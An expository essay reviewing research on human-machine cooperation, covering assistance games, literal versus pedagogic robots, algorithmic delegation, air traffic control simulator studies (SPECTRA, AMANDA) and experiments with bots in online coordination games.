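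People may learn a machine's habits as they work with it. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models this with a person and a robot that have to turn a table together, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If they start in opposite directions, the probability that the person switches to the robot's direction at the next step is her "adaptability", α. In the simplest case, where α is constant, a robot that never gives way waits an average of 1/α steps for her to switch. That is four steps if α is 0.25, but if α is 0, she never switches and the table doesn't turn.

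A robot can also use such a model to plan. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a robot that takes into account how its actions will change what the person does next. It may fail on purpose to teach her something. In one example, the robot begins by moving straight towards two bottles to estimate from her reaction how adaptable she is. Having a model of its partner is a good deal of know-how-to-cooperate, even though this robot may look as rigid as the one in the corridor.

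### A machine designed for the moments when people use it

Unlike the nurse, who cannot choose when she meets the robot, many users decide case by case whether to use a machine. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) model a person who either makes a decision herself or hands it to a machine without reviewing the result. She and the machine have access to different features of the case. The designer must decide how the machine should act, knowing that the person will hand over only the kinds of case in which she expects it to do better than she would.

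Greenwood and colleagues illustrate this with 16 equally likely cases in a grid of four rows and four columns. The person can see which row a case is in and the machine can see which column. The right answer in each case is a number, and the loss is the square of the error:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
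| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

In row 3 the person needs no help, since the answer is always 40. In the other rows she does better by handing over to the machine. If the designer builds the machine to do as well as possible alone, it answers with the average of each column, and the 40s in row 3 distort those averages even though she never asks it about row 3. The team's average loss is then 54.5, but it falls to about 5.3 if the designer leaves row 3 out of the averages. The redesigned machine would be worse alone, with an average loss of about 268 instead of 202. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the difference in team performance between the two kinds of machine can be arbitrarily large.

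The better machine doesn't communicate with the person or adapt to her during use. Its designer has allowed for her choices in advance, so the model strongly supports the step of the reconstructed argument that gives this work to designers. The model also shows that the work can be hard. Finding the best design is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A designer who keeps adjusting the machine to the cases people hand over may settle on a design that is only locally optimal.

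The model assumes that the person knows which cases the machine handles well. If she hands over row 3 by mistake, the redesigned machine's average loss is about 1,049, compared with 590 for the ordinary one. Like the rigid robot, a machine designed for informed users can be worse than the alternative for someone who doesn't know how it behaves.

### Assistance games

The robot and the nurse in the corridor both know what counts as success, but a household robot or a personal assistant often doesn't know what its user wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as what researchers now usually call an assistance game.

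The game has two players, a person and a robot. At the start, chance determines the state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. At every step, both observe the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. A joint policy is a pair of rules for choosing actions, one for the person and one for the robot. The best joint policy gives the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

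The payoff contains no bonus for teaching or learning, but the best joint policy may include both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips, each worth θ to the person, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items, in any combination. The robot sees what she made and makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she much prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), so she does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot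 would make one of each only if θ was exactly 0.5.

For this to work, the robot has to interpret her choice as a message. Making one of each now means "I have no strong preference", which it wouldn't mean if she were simply making what she liked best. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a much faster way to solve these games and applied it to larger ones. In those games too, the person taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she got more of what she wanted.

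A robot that plays its half of such a policy has far more know-how-to-cooperate than the delivery robot. But the best joint policy shows only what a pair could achieve if they had coordinated perfectly beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such coordination would require programming the person as well as the robot, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

### When the robot mistakes doing for teaching

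A robot that interprets every action as a lesson may misread someone who is just doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) analyses this mistake. A literal person simply pursues her goal, and a literal robot interprets her actions on that assumption. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach a literal robot what she wants. A pedagogic robot assumes that it is dealing with a pedagogic person.

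Suppose a robot has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts from even odds and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, concludes that grass is forbidden, since a teacher would otherwise have walked on it. That conclusion is far too strong if the person was just walking to her door.

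Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. A pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so a literal robot can't do better with her. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one because her teaching is meant to improve the result. A literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with him. If a designer doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet, it is safer to assume a literal one.

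They then tested the models on demonstrations that other researchers had collected from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or dangerous. Some participants earned money only for their own moves. Others also earned money when a learner did well after watching them, so they had a reason to teach. The robot had to work out which colours were safe.

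As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just completing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, which the proof does not predict. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the pedagogic robot's added sophistication did not help.

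Part of the reason may be that people teach in different ways, or not at all. The pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, still too high to explain the result. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves more accurately didn't help. Such a model may be better at predicting moves that reveal nothing about the goal, but worse at predicting the few that reveal something.

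### A case for the pedagogic robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot places the last. For a tall shape, one of these goes on top and the other at the side, in either order; for a low shape, both go at the side.

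Suppose she wants the low shape, but the robot initially assigns that a 20 per cent probability. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot calculates that someone who wanted the low shape would always do this and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. The probability of the low shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot completes it by putting its block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have completed the tall shape by putting the last block at the side. Neither move gets her the low shape if the robot's initial probability for it is below one third.

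A pedagogic robot expects someone who wants the tall shape to put her block on top, because only that move would make her goal clear to a literal robot. If she puts it at the side, the robot infers that she wants the low shape and finishes it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives the best possible joint result if each goal has an action that signals it unambiguously, signalling carries no penalty for the person, and she reasons without error.

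Their payoffs also make it possible to check Milli and Dragan's ranking. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. If 20 per cent of people want the low shape, the average payoffs work out as follows:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pedagogic robot | 1.2 | 2 |

The ranking holds. The pedagogic robot does worst with literal people because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, which leads the robot to build the wrong shape. It beats the literal robot on average only if more than half of all users are pedagogic. The corridor example had the same kind of threshold, since a signal was worth having only if the nurse was likely enough to understand it.

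Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are more concerned with control. They argue that a pedagogic robot responds more strongly to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the example, someone who gets the wrong shape from the pedagogic robot can avoid it next time by starting on top. Someone who wants the low shape cannot get it from the literal robot at all. That seems a good reason to accept lower average performance in some jobs, particularly if the same people use the robot every day and can learn its conventions, but a weaker one if the robot mostly meets strangers.

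### Leaving the planning to the person

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) may offer the best theoretical support for a machine with little cooperative ability. In its model, a person and an assistant play a game over many rounds. In each round, the person learns what she currently wants and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then see the reward.

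The assistant can be very simple. It needs to know only which actions it can take and what reward it received, and it learns separately how best to respond to each of the person's actions, without modeling her goals or reasoning. The person works out a plan for both of them, carries out her half, and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that over many rounds, such a pair can earn at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. A cleverer assistant would therefore not raise that guarantee, but it could help the pair reach it sooner. If the pair agree beforehand on a code that lets the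 person announce a change of plan, halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds, rather than about 16 times without the code.

Only one party adapts to the other in each case, the nurse to the robot in the corridor and the assistant to the person here. Both arrangements avoid the difficulty Klein and colleagues raised about adaptive agents, that each party has to keep adjusting to a partner who is also changing.

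A real person probably could not do the person's part, which involves solving a large optimisation problem in every round. The assistant also has to see the reward, so in practice somebody might have to rate each response. The result concerns total reward over a long period, and the assistant learns that an action is bad by trying it. That may be acceptable for a music recommendation but not for a robot in a corridor.

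### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume a shared payoff, but a hospital that wants fast deliveries and a visitor who wants to get past safely do not have quite the same interests. Dafoe and colleagues call for more research on such mixed motives. The corridor example does not allow for a visitor who knows that the robot always stops for people and steps in front of it for fun.

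The models also assume values that a designer would have to measure. The threshold of 0.945 is useful only to someone who knows *r* fairly precisely, and estimating *r* to within two percentage points would take about 500 observed signals. These observations would have to come from the people who use the corridor. Staff might get better at reading the signal over time, but new visitors who had never seen it would keep arriving.

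The model also leaves out attention. The nurse in the example is always free to notice a signal, but a real nurse may be pushing a bed or talking to a patient, and *r* will be lower at those moments. She may also find it tiring to keep watching the robot, and the payoffs don't include that effort. If it lowered her payoff by more than 0.6 per meeting, she would be worse off with a robot whose signals she always understood than with a rigid robot she could ignore.

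## Simulator experiments in air traffic control

Researchers can measure some of what those models leave out, including attention and effort, by having professionals work with a machine in a simulator. A group at the University of Valenciennes in northern France did this with air traffic controllers from about 1990 until well into the 2000s. In the first experiments, called SPECTRA, the machine took over whole conflicts between aircraft and solved them in its own way. In the later AMANDA project, the controllers made the plan and the machine worked out the details. This moved much of the work of cooperating onto the controllers and a shared display, so the programme is probably the most direct test of whether a machine has to do that work itself.

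Millot and Lemoine, who both worked on the SPECTRA experiments, had already made know-how-to-cooperate a condition for any cooperative support system, so the group did not set out to show that machines can do without it.

### Two controllers and a machine for pairs of aircraft

In France, a radar controller and a planning controller manage each sector of airspace together, though their titles vary from paper to paper. The radar controller watches the traffic, talks to the pilots and resolves conflicts, for example by telling one aircraft to turn or change level. The planning controller agrees with neighbouring sectors on how aircraft will enter and leave, looks for conflicts that are still some minutes away and tries to keep the radar controller's workload manageable.

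When a sector became too busy, the control centre would split it in two. Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues (1996) explain in *Cooperation between Humans and Machines* that sectors could not be split indefinitely, because smaller sectors require more coordination between neighbours and leave less room to resolve conflicts. They tried instead to reduce the radar controller's workload with an expert system called SAINTEX.

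SAINTEX could do only one task, which it handled from start to finish. It detected a conflict, calculated a turn for one of the aircraft, sent the instruction at the right moment and later put the aircraft back on course. The first version dealt only with two aircraft in level flight on straight routes, which are typical of night traffic. Because SAINTEX solved the whole conflict by its own strategy, giving it a conflict was task allocation.

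SAINTEX worked on pairs of aircraft, but a third aircraft can change how a controller would solve a conflict. Suppose A and B are going to pass too close to each other, and the obvious solution is to turn A behind B. If the turn would take A towards C, a controller will probably treat all three as one problem and may turn B instead. SAINTEX's designers knew that other aircraft could complicate a conflict. According to *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes* (Lemoine Pacaux, 1998), SAINTEX left a conflict to the controllers if another aircraft would enter a fixed zone around it, which included a 40-mile circle centred on the point where the routes crossed.

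But controllers don't use a fixed zone. According to *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems* (Debernard, Guiost and colleagues, 2009), a controller may include another aircraft in a problem depending on his abilities and workload, so his definition of the conflict could differ from SAINTEX's. If aircraft C is just outside the zone, SAINTEX will offer to solve the conflict between A and B, and its solution may spoil the controller's plan for all three.

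### Who hands over the conflict

The first experiment, SPECTRA V1, simulated only the radar controller's job. Lemoine and colleagues report results for nine qualified controllers, who managed an imaginary sector with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts, enough to overload them. Each controller worked once without help and once in each of two modes. In the explicit mode, he chose which of the simpler conflicts to give to SAINTEX. In the implicit mode, a computer estimated the demands of the traffic on him. When they passed a set limit, the computer gave SAINTEX the solvable conflict with the nearest deadline, and the controller could not take it back.

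Eight of the nine controllers found the work hardest without help. Of these eight, four reported less workload when they chose and four when the computer did. Safety, which the researchers measured by the number of near misses relative to conflicts, was also better with SAINTEX than without it, and seemed best in the implicit mode.

Lemoine Pacaux also reports on six trainees, whose results differed. The qualified controllers triggered far fewer alarms in the implicit mode but preferred the explicit mode because they wanted to keep control of SAINTEX, particularly as they were legally responsible for any error. The trainees did better in the explicit mode, where they could give SAINTEX more conflicts, but preferred the implicit mode, which spared them from allocating conflicts themselves. Each group did better in the mode it liked less, which is a reason not to rely on users' preferences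 when deciding how much control to give them.

All the participants worked first without help, then in the explicit mode, then in the implicit mode. Some of the qualified controllers' success in the implicit mode may therefore come from practice, and Lemoine Pacaux warns that the design did not remove this effect. Practice does not easily explain the trainees' results, however, because they did worse in the implicit mode than in the explicit mode.

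Each mode also had a fault unrelated to SAINTEX's skill at solving conflicts. In the explicit mode, the radar controller had to look ahead and divide up the work as well as do his share of it. The implicit mode reacted only to the demands of the moment. If a controller with time to spare started on an easy conflict and a difficult one then appeared that only he could solve, the computer could no longer take over the easy one.

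The researchers designed SPECTRA V2 to correct both faults by involving the planning controller, whose job was already to look ahead. They placed a screen between the two workstations to show the expected traffic and conflicts. In the explicit mode, either controller could hand a conflict to SAINTEX. In the assisted mode, a program called PLAF predicted when the radar controller would be overloaded and made a first allocation, which only the planning controller could change. Three pairs of qualified controllers from the Reims centre worked in both modes and without help. This time the researchers rotated the order of the conditions and the traffic scenarios, which had about 60 aircraft an hour.

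About a third of the traffic went to SAINTEX. The controllers said this reduced the radar controller's workload and let him concentrate on harder conflicts. All the radar controllers preferred to leave the allocation to their colleague, who got more information, got it earlier and perhaps had more time. They generally accepted his decisions.

The planning controllers did not hand over every conflict that SAINTEX could solve. Before handing one over, they wanted to be sure that the radar controller was overloaded and that SAINTEX's solution would work without creating another conflict. Even then, they would have liked to change the strategy or the time of the instruction, but they could only accept the solution as it was or resolve the conflict themselves. Debernard and colleagues later attributed this sort of caution to limited trust, and noted that controllers wanted to be able to take back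 conflicts they had handed over.

SPECTRA V2 also seems to have helped the two controllers work together. Either could draw the other's attention to a conflict without speaking, by highlighting an aircraft on both radar screens or marking an item on its electronic flight strip. A planning controller could underline a destination in green if the aircraft had to descend, or in red if there was a problem with the descent. Debernard and colleagues say these marks let the controllers make decisions without talking all the time. The controllers also seemed to plan more and react less to events. SAINTEX contributed to this by relieving them of work, but the marks were a way for people to communicate and required no cooperative ability from SAINTEX.

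The simulator took away other ways of cooperating. The controllers did not speak to pilots or neighbouring sectors, so they could not overhear each other's conversations as they would at work, and had to look for the same information on a screen. They told the researchers that SAINTEX would be no use in the traffic of the time, which had too few conflicts to be worth sharing. It also took no account of weather, military zones, breakdowns or the behaviour of pilots.

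Controllers who hand over a whole conflict may become complacent and stop checking the machine's work. The radar controllers in SPECTRA V2 said that they went on checking SAINTEX, just as they checked the automatic systems in their own centre. This calls for some caution, because they tended to leave a conflict with SAINTEX when a trusted colleague had put it there, and only one radar controller in three took the time to study the planning screen. Neither habit amounts to complacency, but we can't know from the controllers' own accounts whether they would notice a mistake. Testing that would require making SAINTEX give a wrong solution from time to time.

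### What controllers tell each other

The three-aircraft example suggests that task allocation works smoothly only if the person and the machine's designers divide the work into tasks in the same way. With function delegation, the machine takes over a step within a plan that the person has already made, so the two are less likely to disagree about what the problem is. But the person has to communicate the plan to the machine.

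The French researchers studied controllers cooperating without a machine to find out what a machine would need to be told. Hoc and Carlier (2002), in *Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation*, put two radar controllers in charge of the same busy sector and analysed their conversations. Building and updating a common frame of reference was a crucial part of the controllers' cooperation, and it also helped them detect and resolve interference implicitly.

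Another experiment, the first stage of AMANDA, used six teams of one planning controller and two radar controllers. Each radar controller could give instructions only to his own aircraft, so the two had to cooperate whenever a conflict involved aircraft from both. Debernard and colleagues report that controllers volunteered information in 58 per cent of the exchanges they coded and requested it in only 15 per cent. When the controllers' views of the situation differed, one of them imposed his own in 58 per cent of cases and gave way in 19 per cent. They negotiated in the remaining 23 per cent, mostly about strategy.

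Timing also seems to have mattered. One team shared a lot of information early and had very little interference to sort out later. Another team said little in the first ten minutes, then had to deal with interference when the aircraft were close to conflict. These are only two teams, but the pattern makes sense, because controllers who discuss a conflict early can still change the plan easily.

A machine that joined such a team as an equal would have to negotiate about strategy, because the controllers negotiated about strategy more than anything else. Debernard and colleagues considered this very difficult to build at the time, since two people can persuade each other with a brief, symbolic explanation, whereas a machine of that period needed everything spelt out. The designers therefore left strategy to the controllers. *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported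 by a Meta-Common Workspace*, by Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, explains that this was meant to avoid conflicts over decisions. The designers restricted the machine's autonomy where it was likely to interfere harmfully, and left it free to do the calculations.

Guiost and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Endsley and Kaber that give this some support. The experiments compared several ways of dividing work between person and machine on a task inspired by air traffic control. Performance was best when the person produced the solutions and the machine carried them out. It was worse when the two shared the decision than when either made it alone. People also coped most easily with a system failure when automation was fairly low.

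### How AMANDA divides the work

The machine in AMANDA is called STAR. It and the two controllers deal with a conflict as follows:

1. A controller who detects a problem groups the aircraft concerned into a "cluster". This contains at least two aircraft in conflict and any others that he thinks could get in the way.
2. One of the controllers states a rough plan, or directive, such as "turn AFR365 behind AAL347". He doesn't have to say when the aircraft should turn or how far.
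3. STAR works out a number of trajectories that fit the directive and selects one. Its criteria include the controllers' preferences, the distance between aircraft, the number of instructions and the size of the largest deviation. The result is a precise instruction for later, such as "turn AFR365 30° to the left at 22:35".
4. If the new trajectory would cause another conflict, STAR adds the third aircraft to the cluster as a warning. The controllers can then add a directive or a constraint, or tell STAR to ignore that aircraft because they will deal with it themselves.
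5. If the controllers accept the trajectory, they decide whether to delegate its execution to STAR. Before it sends an instruction, STAR checks again that this will not create a new conflict.

The controller can now put A, B and C into one cluster and say which aircraft should turn. If she forgets C and tells STAR to turn A, STAR will add C to the cluster when it finds that the turn would bring A and C too close together.

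The common work space is a second screen next to the radar image. It shows the clusters, directives and instructions, and so contains much of what the controllers in the earlier experiments had told each other aloud. One view lists all the clusters, while another shows the aircraft in a single cluster with their predicted trajectories. This second view keeps the rest of the traffic on the screen in grey, because an earlier study with seven pairs of controllers had suggested that people could lose sight of the wider situation while they worked on one problem.

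The common work space is as useful between the two controllers as between them and STAR. A planning controller can prepare a cluster in a side column and publish it only when he is sure of his diagnosis. The radar controller then receives a problem that is already defined, perhaps with a plan attached. By choosing when to publish, the planning controller can also regulate how much work reaches the radar controller at once.

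STAR needs very little know-how-to-cooperate for this. The controllers enter their intentions as directives, so STAR doesn't have to infer them, and the planning controller judges when one of them is overloaded. Debernard and colleagues nevertheless wanted STAR to be more cooperative than SAINTEX, and it is, because it works within other agents' plans. But it has less to cooperate about than SAINTEX, because it has no strategy of its own that could clash with theirs.

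STAR does have some cooperative ability, however. It performs one half of mutual control when it warns that a directive would bring a third aircraft into conflict, and the controllers perform the other half when they accept or reject its trajectory. AMANDA therefore shows at most that a little know-how-to-cooperate can be enough for a job like this. A version of STAR that calculated every trajectory without checking for further conflicts would better test whether a machine needs any know-how-to-cooperate, but the researchers did not try one.

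### What happened when controllers used it

Debernard and colleagues tested AMANDA with three pairs of professional controllers, who each spent two days with the system. After training, each pair worked in three situations, and the researchers again varied the order and the traffic. Each scenario lasted 45 minutes and had 36 to 42 aircraft, twice the usual number.

In situation A, STAR was off and the controllers had only the common work space. In B, the planning controller built the clusters and set the strategy, and the radar controller decided whether to accept STAR's trajectory and delegate it. He could also replace the strategy with his own. In C, the planning controller still built the clusters, but the radar controller set the strategy.

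The comparison between B and C is the most interesting, because STAR was the same in both and only the two controllers' tasks differed. In B, the planning controller was busier than when STAR was off, but the radar controller's activity stayed about the same. In C, the radar controller was busier than without STAR, because he had to formulate plans for the machine as well as manage the aircraft. Debernard and colleagues concluded that B was the best arrangement.

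The controllers' own workload ratings point the same way, though less clearly. They rated C significantly heavier than A, but the differences between A and B and between B and C were not significant. With only three pairs of controllers, those nonsignificant differences are weak evidence either way, and Debernard and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few controllers for reliable statistics. Still, the results don't show that delegating work to STAR made anyone's job easier, although Guiost and colleagues had claimed that delegation and shared information reduced workload. The test could not measure the effect of the common work space because it was present in all three situations.

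The safety results have the same limitation. Guiost and colleagues report that the conflict alert, which warns of aircraft about to come too close, never went off, even with twice the real amount of traffic. That includes the runs without STAR, so the lack of alerts is not evidence that STAR improved safety. The common work space may have prevented the alerts, or the controllers may have been skilled enough to avoid them without it. Testing this would require a fourth condition, with neither STAR nor the common work space.

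STAR did slightly worse than the controllers on fuel. Consumption was lowest without it in about two thirds of cases, though only by 1 or 2 per cent. Debernard and colleagues attribute this to STAR keeping aircraft at least 12 nautical miles apart, when the standard was 6.

The controllers adopted the work space readily, creating a cluster for 93 per cent of conflicts. When STAR was available, they added a directive or a timed instruction to 75 per cent of the clusters and delegated 63 per cent of those to STAR. But they delegated only 24 per cent of these completely, or about one in nine of all clusters. Otherwise, they often let STAR send the first instruction and then turned the aircraft back towards its route themselves, because STAR would have waited for its full 12 miles.

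These interventions are better evidence about complacency than the SPECTRA questionnaires. A controller who steps in to shorten a detour must have been watching the aircraft, and Debernard and colleagues take the habit as a sign that the controllers were monitoring conflicts properly. It is weaker evidence about the conflicts they handed over completely. If STAR had used a narrower margin, the controllers would have had less reason to step in and might have watched it less closely.

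Who set the strategy also affected how much the controllers delegated. They delegated a larger share of solutions in C than in B (56 per cent against 41), but were more willing to hand one over completely in B, doing so for 30 per cent of problems with two aircraft and 45 per cent of those with three. Problems with three aircraft were the kind that had been awkward for SAINTEX. The controllers may have been willing to hand these over because a person had already decided what the problem was and how to solve it, although three pairs are too few to rule out chance.

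The controllers complained that the system was awkward to use because defining a directive took too many steps. This is a direct result of leaving the cooperation to people. With SAINTEX, controllers only had to decide to hand over a conflict, whereas with STAR someone had to describe the problem and the plan. A planning controller with time to spare can do this, but the arrangement would be harder to justify for a person working alone, who would be in much the same position as the radar controller in situation C.

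The participants were also trained professionals who already knew how to divide work between themselves. In both projects, the researchers who evaluated the system had helped build it, which may have biased them in its favour. To their credit, they reported that fuel consumption and workload were no better with STAR, and they planned a larger trial with a third version of AMANDA.

### Other ways to divide the sky

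In *The Common Work Space for the Support of Supervision and Human-Machine Cooperation*, Debernard, Riera and Poulain (2014) later apply the common work space outside air traffic control, to the reprocessing of nuclear fuel, where automation already does most of the work. They want to keep the operator actively looking for faults, so they have the operator and the machine compare their assessments of the situation.

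Research on delegation also continues in air traffic control. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues have specified a digital assistant that takes on more or fewer tasks according to explicit rules, but only non-critical support tasks.

*Flight-Based Control Allocation* rejects dividing tasks or functions between controller and machine. It argues that such divisions make the two work in series, each waiting on the other, and eventually push the controller into supervising the machine. It proposes instead to give each full control over different flights. The controller would not have to describe a plan to the machine or approve its trajectories. As long as the flights stay apart, neither needs to know how to cooperate.

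If the machine's aircraft is heading towards the controller's, each agent has authority over only one of the two aircraft, like the two radar controllers in the AMANDA teams. The machine and the controller could discuss which one should turn. A machine that can't do this needs either a rule that decides this in advance or a controller who is always ready to move his own aircraft out of the way.

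## Experiments that put non-cooperating machines among people

SPECTRA V2 seemed to help two air traffic controllers work together, although its machine had no model of either of them. But the controllers already had to share a sector as part of their job. Since 2015, researchers have tested whether such a machine can also help strangers cooperate. They have added simple programs to groups of people playing games online, and placed machines between people who are driving towards each other or exchanging messages.

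### Random moves in a colouring game

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online and divided them into 230 groups. Each group occupied a network of 20 positions, in which a few positions had many neighbours and most had few. Every player chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour, which was possible in every network. Players could see only their own colour and their neighbours' colours, so someone with no conflicts might not know why the game was still going. Players received $2 for taking part and a bonus of up to $3, which shrank over time and disappeared after five minutes.

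In 30 of the groups, all the players were people. In another 180, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three of the people. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot compared its colour with its neighbours' colours and switched if another colour was less common among them. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers put the bots in the positions with the most neighbours, in those with the fewest, or in random positions. This made nine combinations, with 20 groups in each.

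The bots clearly helped only when they had 10 per cent randomness and occupied the best-connected positions. With that combination, 17 of the 20 groups (85 per cent) solved the problem in time, compared with 20 of the 30 all-human groups (67 per cent). The median time fell from 232 seconds to 103.

A constructed example shows how a random move can free a stuck group. Ann and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Each also has one orange neighbour and one purple one, so whichever colour either of them switches to will still match a neighbour's. Ann's orange neighbour, Cal, could turn purple, which would let Ann turn orange. But Cal's neighbours are all green, so he has no conflict of his own and no reason to move. If Cal is a bot that occasionally picks a colour at random, it will probably turn purple before long, and Ann can then turn orange.

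Too much randomness causes new conflicts. When bots held the best-connected positions, those with no randomness reduced the number of conflicts, but conflicts like Ann and Ben's lasted longer. Bots with 30 per cent randomness shortened those conflicts but increased the total number. At 10 per cent, both measures improved, partly because people began to play differently. People near the centre became more willing to try a colour that looked wrong, while those at the edges became steadier. Even pairs of people with no bot next to them spent less time stuck.

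The headline figures make the result look more secure than it is. The supplement shows that in seven of the nine combinations, a smaller share of groups succeeded than when all the players were people, although none of the seven was significantly slower. With nine comparisons, there was a fair chance that one would look good by luck. Shirado and Christakis first ran an overall test, which showed that the conditions did not all perform alike, but a strict correction for nine comparisons would also require a p-value below about 0.0056 for the winning combination. Of the five tests in the supplement, only the one that allows for the difficulty of each network meets that standard.

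Another 340 people played on the same 20 networks as the winning groups, but knew which of their neighbours were bots. They typically took about 153 seconds, compared with 103 seconds for the groups that didn't know. The difference was not statistically significant, which is reassuring, but with so few groups the experiment could have missed a real effect of knowing about the bots.

### Who knew what the group needed

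These bots have a little know-how-to-cooperate. Two neighbours with the same colour interfere with each other in Hoc's sense, and a bot that switches to a less common colour is dealing with that interference. It has no model of the people around it and no information about the rest of the network.

The remaining 20 groups are a better test of a machine with no cooperative ability. In each, three of the best-connected positions kept the same colour for the whole game, whatever anyone else did. The researchers had chosen these colours in advance to fit a complete solution. Eighteen of these groups succeeded, and their times did not differ significantly from those of the groups with the best bots.

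But this works only if the designers already know the entire network and how to solve it. When the researchers fixed three colours at random in simulated networks, 62 per cent of the networks became impossible to solve. The noisy bots needed much less advance knowledge, but someone still had to choose how random they were and where to put them, and most of the choices the researchers tried did not help.

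Asking the players which bots they preferred would not have led to the right choice, because players were less satisfied with their neighbours the noisier the bots were. They preferred bots with no randomness, just as the controllers in the first SPECTRA experiment preferred the mode in which they performed worse. One player who knew about the bots kept changing colour so that the bots could find a colour that suited their other neighbours. The bots could not help this player in return except by accident.

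Gächter (2017), in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, points out that people in real organisations often have local as well as collective incentives. In the colouring game, by contrast, players earned the bonus only if the whole group succeeded, so nobody lost money by giving up a colour that worked for them locally. An employee whose pay depends on her own department's results might refuse to change what she is doing, and a colleague's random disruption could simply annoy her.

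### Bots that rearrange ties

A later experiment, reported in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), gave people a reason not to cooperate. Groups of 16 people played 30 rounds of a game with money. In each round, a player could either keep her money or pay 5 cents per neighbour so that each neighbour received 10 cents. A player whose five neighbours all pay receives 50 cents whether or not she pays, and paying would cost her 25, so she earns more in that round by keeping her money, but if everybody does this, nobody earns anything.

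Players could also change whom they were connected to. After each round, a few of them had the chance to form or break a tie with another player, knowing whether that player had just paid. The researchers then gave each person one extra neighbour, a bot that always paid. In some groups, the bot also offered its human neighbour an additional chance to change a tie with someone else, which the person could decline. Eight groups played under each condition, with these results:

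| What the bots offered | Players paying in round 1 | Players paying in round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No bots in the group | 65% | 36% |
| A change to a tie with a random player | 67% | 68% |
| A new tie with someone who had paid | 70% | 32% |
| A chance to cut a tie with someone who had not paid | 60% | 79% |

Bots that set a good example but offered no ties made no material difference, and neither did bots that copied their human neighbour's previous move.

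Introducing people to cooperative players did so much harm because the introductions also went to players who kept their money. These players gained 10 cents a round from each new cooperative neighbour, who paid 5 cents and got nothing back. Cutting ties had the opposite effect because it left players who paid mostly connected to each other, and they gradually began to earn more than those who didn't.

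The groups that could cut ties happened to start with the lowest rate of cooperation, so part of their improvement may have been a return to a more typical level. That cannot explain all of it, since they finished at 79 per cent, above the first experiment's average starting rate of 68 per cent.

The bots that raised cooperation and those that lowered it were almost equally simple. They could all see what players had just done and offer a tie, and they differed only in the rule they followed. A well-meaning designer could easily have chosen the rule of making introductions. The experiment supports the view that designers can supply the cooperative know-how in advance, if they test their ideas first.

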